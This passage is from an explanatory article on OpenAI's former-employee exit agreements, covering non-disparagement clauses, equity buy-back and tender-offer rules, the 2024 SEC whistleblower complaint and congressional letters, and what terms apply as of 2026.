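OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual. Piper said this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. There is a fair reason for the exception, since OpenAI had also promised not to disparage these people and could not cancel the whole agreement on its own. It could have offered to cancel both promises, but no such offer has come to light. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, so some of those who knew OpenAI's leadership best may still be unable to criticise it.

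Critics also doubted that the memo bound OpenAI. Barnes pointed out that the release could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, whereas OpenAI had sent an email. Others objected that former employees had given nothing in exchange for the new promise.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because section 1541 of California's Civil Code allows a party to give up in writing an obligation owed to it, without receiving anything new in return. An email saying that OpenAI "is releasing" someone probably qualifies. One saying that it "does not intend to enforce" is less likely to, since a company can change its intentions. Even so, a former employee who criticised OpenAI after reading those words could argue that the company had waived its rights, and OpenAI would have to explain to an arbitrator why it had told the press and the Senate that such people were free to speak.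 OpenAI wrote to current and former employees again in July, but nobody has reported receiving an amendment for both sides to sign.

The memo did not mention OpenAI's right to buy out former employees at "fair market value" either. The company answered in June that it had never made anyone sell for $0, but that statement covered only the past. Later sales gave former employees some protection in practice. By December 2024 an outside investor was offering $210 a share, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue in good faith that the same equity was worth nothing.

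### Who could sell?

OpenAI's control over tender offers was the most serious gap, and the company narrowed it. In June 2024 it told employees it had changed its rules so that current and former staff could "participate equally" in its annual share sales. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that the earlier rules had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. In May, OpenAI had assured Vox that former employees could sell at the same price wherever they worked. Both accounts can be true if the penalty limited how much people could sell, but in that case OpenAI's assurance left out the important restriction.

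Current and former employees had the same limit when OpenAI let them sell equity to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. About 400 people were eligible, all holding equity issued more than two years earlier, and each could sell up to $10 million. The eligible equity came to $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion, so $400 million would go unsold if everyone tried to sell as much as they could.

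Current employees had priority in selling their equity, so any shortfall would have affected only former ones. OpenAI guaranteed each former employee a sale of at least $2 million. Someone who had left with $2 million in equity was therefore in the same position as a current employee, but a person with $10 million might have had to keep $8 million.

This was still a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier threat to exclude the employee who hired a lawyer. Goldman noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed to meet the criteria, which suggests that OpenAI no longer shut out competitors. It is unknown whether anyone who had refused to sign the exit papers sold equity in this round.

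### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote about OpenAI's exit terms to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The letter followed a formal complaint, ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from hindering anyone who wants to report possible securities violations to the agency.

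The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements themselves were secret. They also alleged that employees had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

The exit release published by Vox best supports the allegation about rewards. The alleged consent requirement probably came from a different OpenAI contract, since the release allowed signers to contact government agencies.

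Replacing the contracts might not have protected OpenAI. The lawyers cited the SEC's 2015 case against KBR, an engineering company. The agency sanctioned KBR over a confidentiality statement even though the company had agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it.

### Three letters from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to Altman three times in under three weeks. The first letter came from Brian Schatz and four other senators (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The others came from Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, and from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), both from Massachusetts.

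| Letter | What it asked about exit terms | Reply due | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five senators, 22 July | Will OpenAI stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? Will it drop other penalties, such as blocking sales in tender offers? | 13 August | Kwon, 31 July |
| Grassley, 1 August | Has OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions? If so, what is the new text? | 15 August | None known |
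| Warren and Trahan, 8 August | What did the May and July notices and the updated documents say? | 22 August | None known |

NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon, who signed the reply to the five senators, wrote that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual. Warren and Trahan later summarised his letter as voiding the provisions for "all current and former employees", without mentioning the exception.

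Kwon did not really answer the senators' question about tender offers. They had asked about blocked sales, but he replied that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and had told staff in May and July that it never would, whatever they had signed. The omission is odd, because he could have cited the fairer rules OpenAI had announced in June.

Altman went further the next day, writing on X that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. If so, OpenAI had given up its power to cancel equity, not just promised not to use it. The company has not published an amended Aestas agreement that would confirm this.

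Kwon's letter also described an anonymous "Integrity Line", which OpenAI had introduced in March 2024 so that staff could raise concerns about safety or breaches of the law. By Kwon's account, his team caught the clawback provision about a month later, so OpenAI's exit papers still threatened the equity of departing employees when the line was introduced.

Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and whether anyone had been disciplined for using it. OpenAI's handbook now told employees that they could report to any government agency, and they also asked which document would prevail if an employment or severance agreement conflicted with it. The handbook's permission would be of little use to an employee whose signed agreement overrode it.

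Grassley also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced. His staff had already asked the company for records twice in July.

Neither the SEC nor any other agency has announced a finding or penalty against OpenAI over the exit agreements. That is weak evidence that the company complied with the law, because the SEC keeps whistleblower complaints confidential and often closes investigations without announcing them.

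### What applies now?

No OpenAI exit contract from after the 2024 changes has become public, so the current terms are known mainly from the company's own descriptions. According to those, someone leaving in late 2026 keeps their vested equity without signing a release, and the standard exit papers don't ban criticism. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and moved to ordinary stock. It has not disclosed whether its old buy-out right or its power to choose who can sell carried over to employees' shares.

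Deleting the non-disparagement clause does not release former employees from their duty to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. Barnes considered that duty a bigger obstacle to criticism than the clause, which mattered only when a critic was relying on public information. Deleting the clause also does not address another of her worries, that a company might informally pressure critics, for example by making life harder for their friends who still work there.

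When Julia Villagra left as head of HR in August 2025, Kwon took interim charge of the department. Yoon had run it when she and Kwon signed the separation letter.

OpenAI also kept control over whether people could donate their equity. Barnes pledged in 2021 to give away 80 per cent of hers, but the company did not let her donate it, and she eventually sold it. In November 2025, OpenAI told current and former staff that they could again donate eligible equity to charity, after a delay of roughly 18 months, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

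A stock market listing would help former employees more than any of these changes, because they could then sell their shares without waiting for a tender offer, usually after a lock-up period of a few months. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing. But in August CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported on another tender offer and said it could be a sign that the company was in no hurry to go public.
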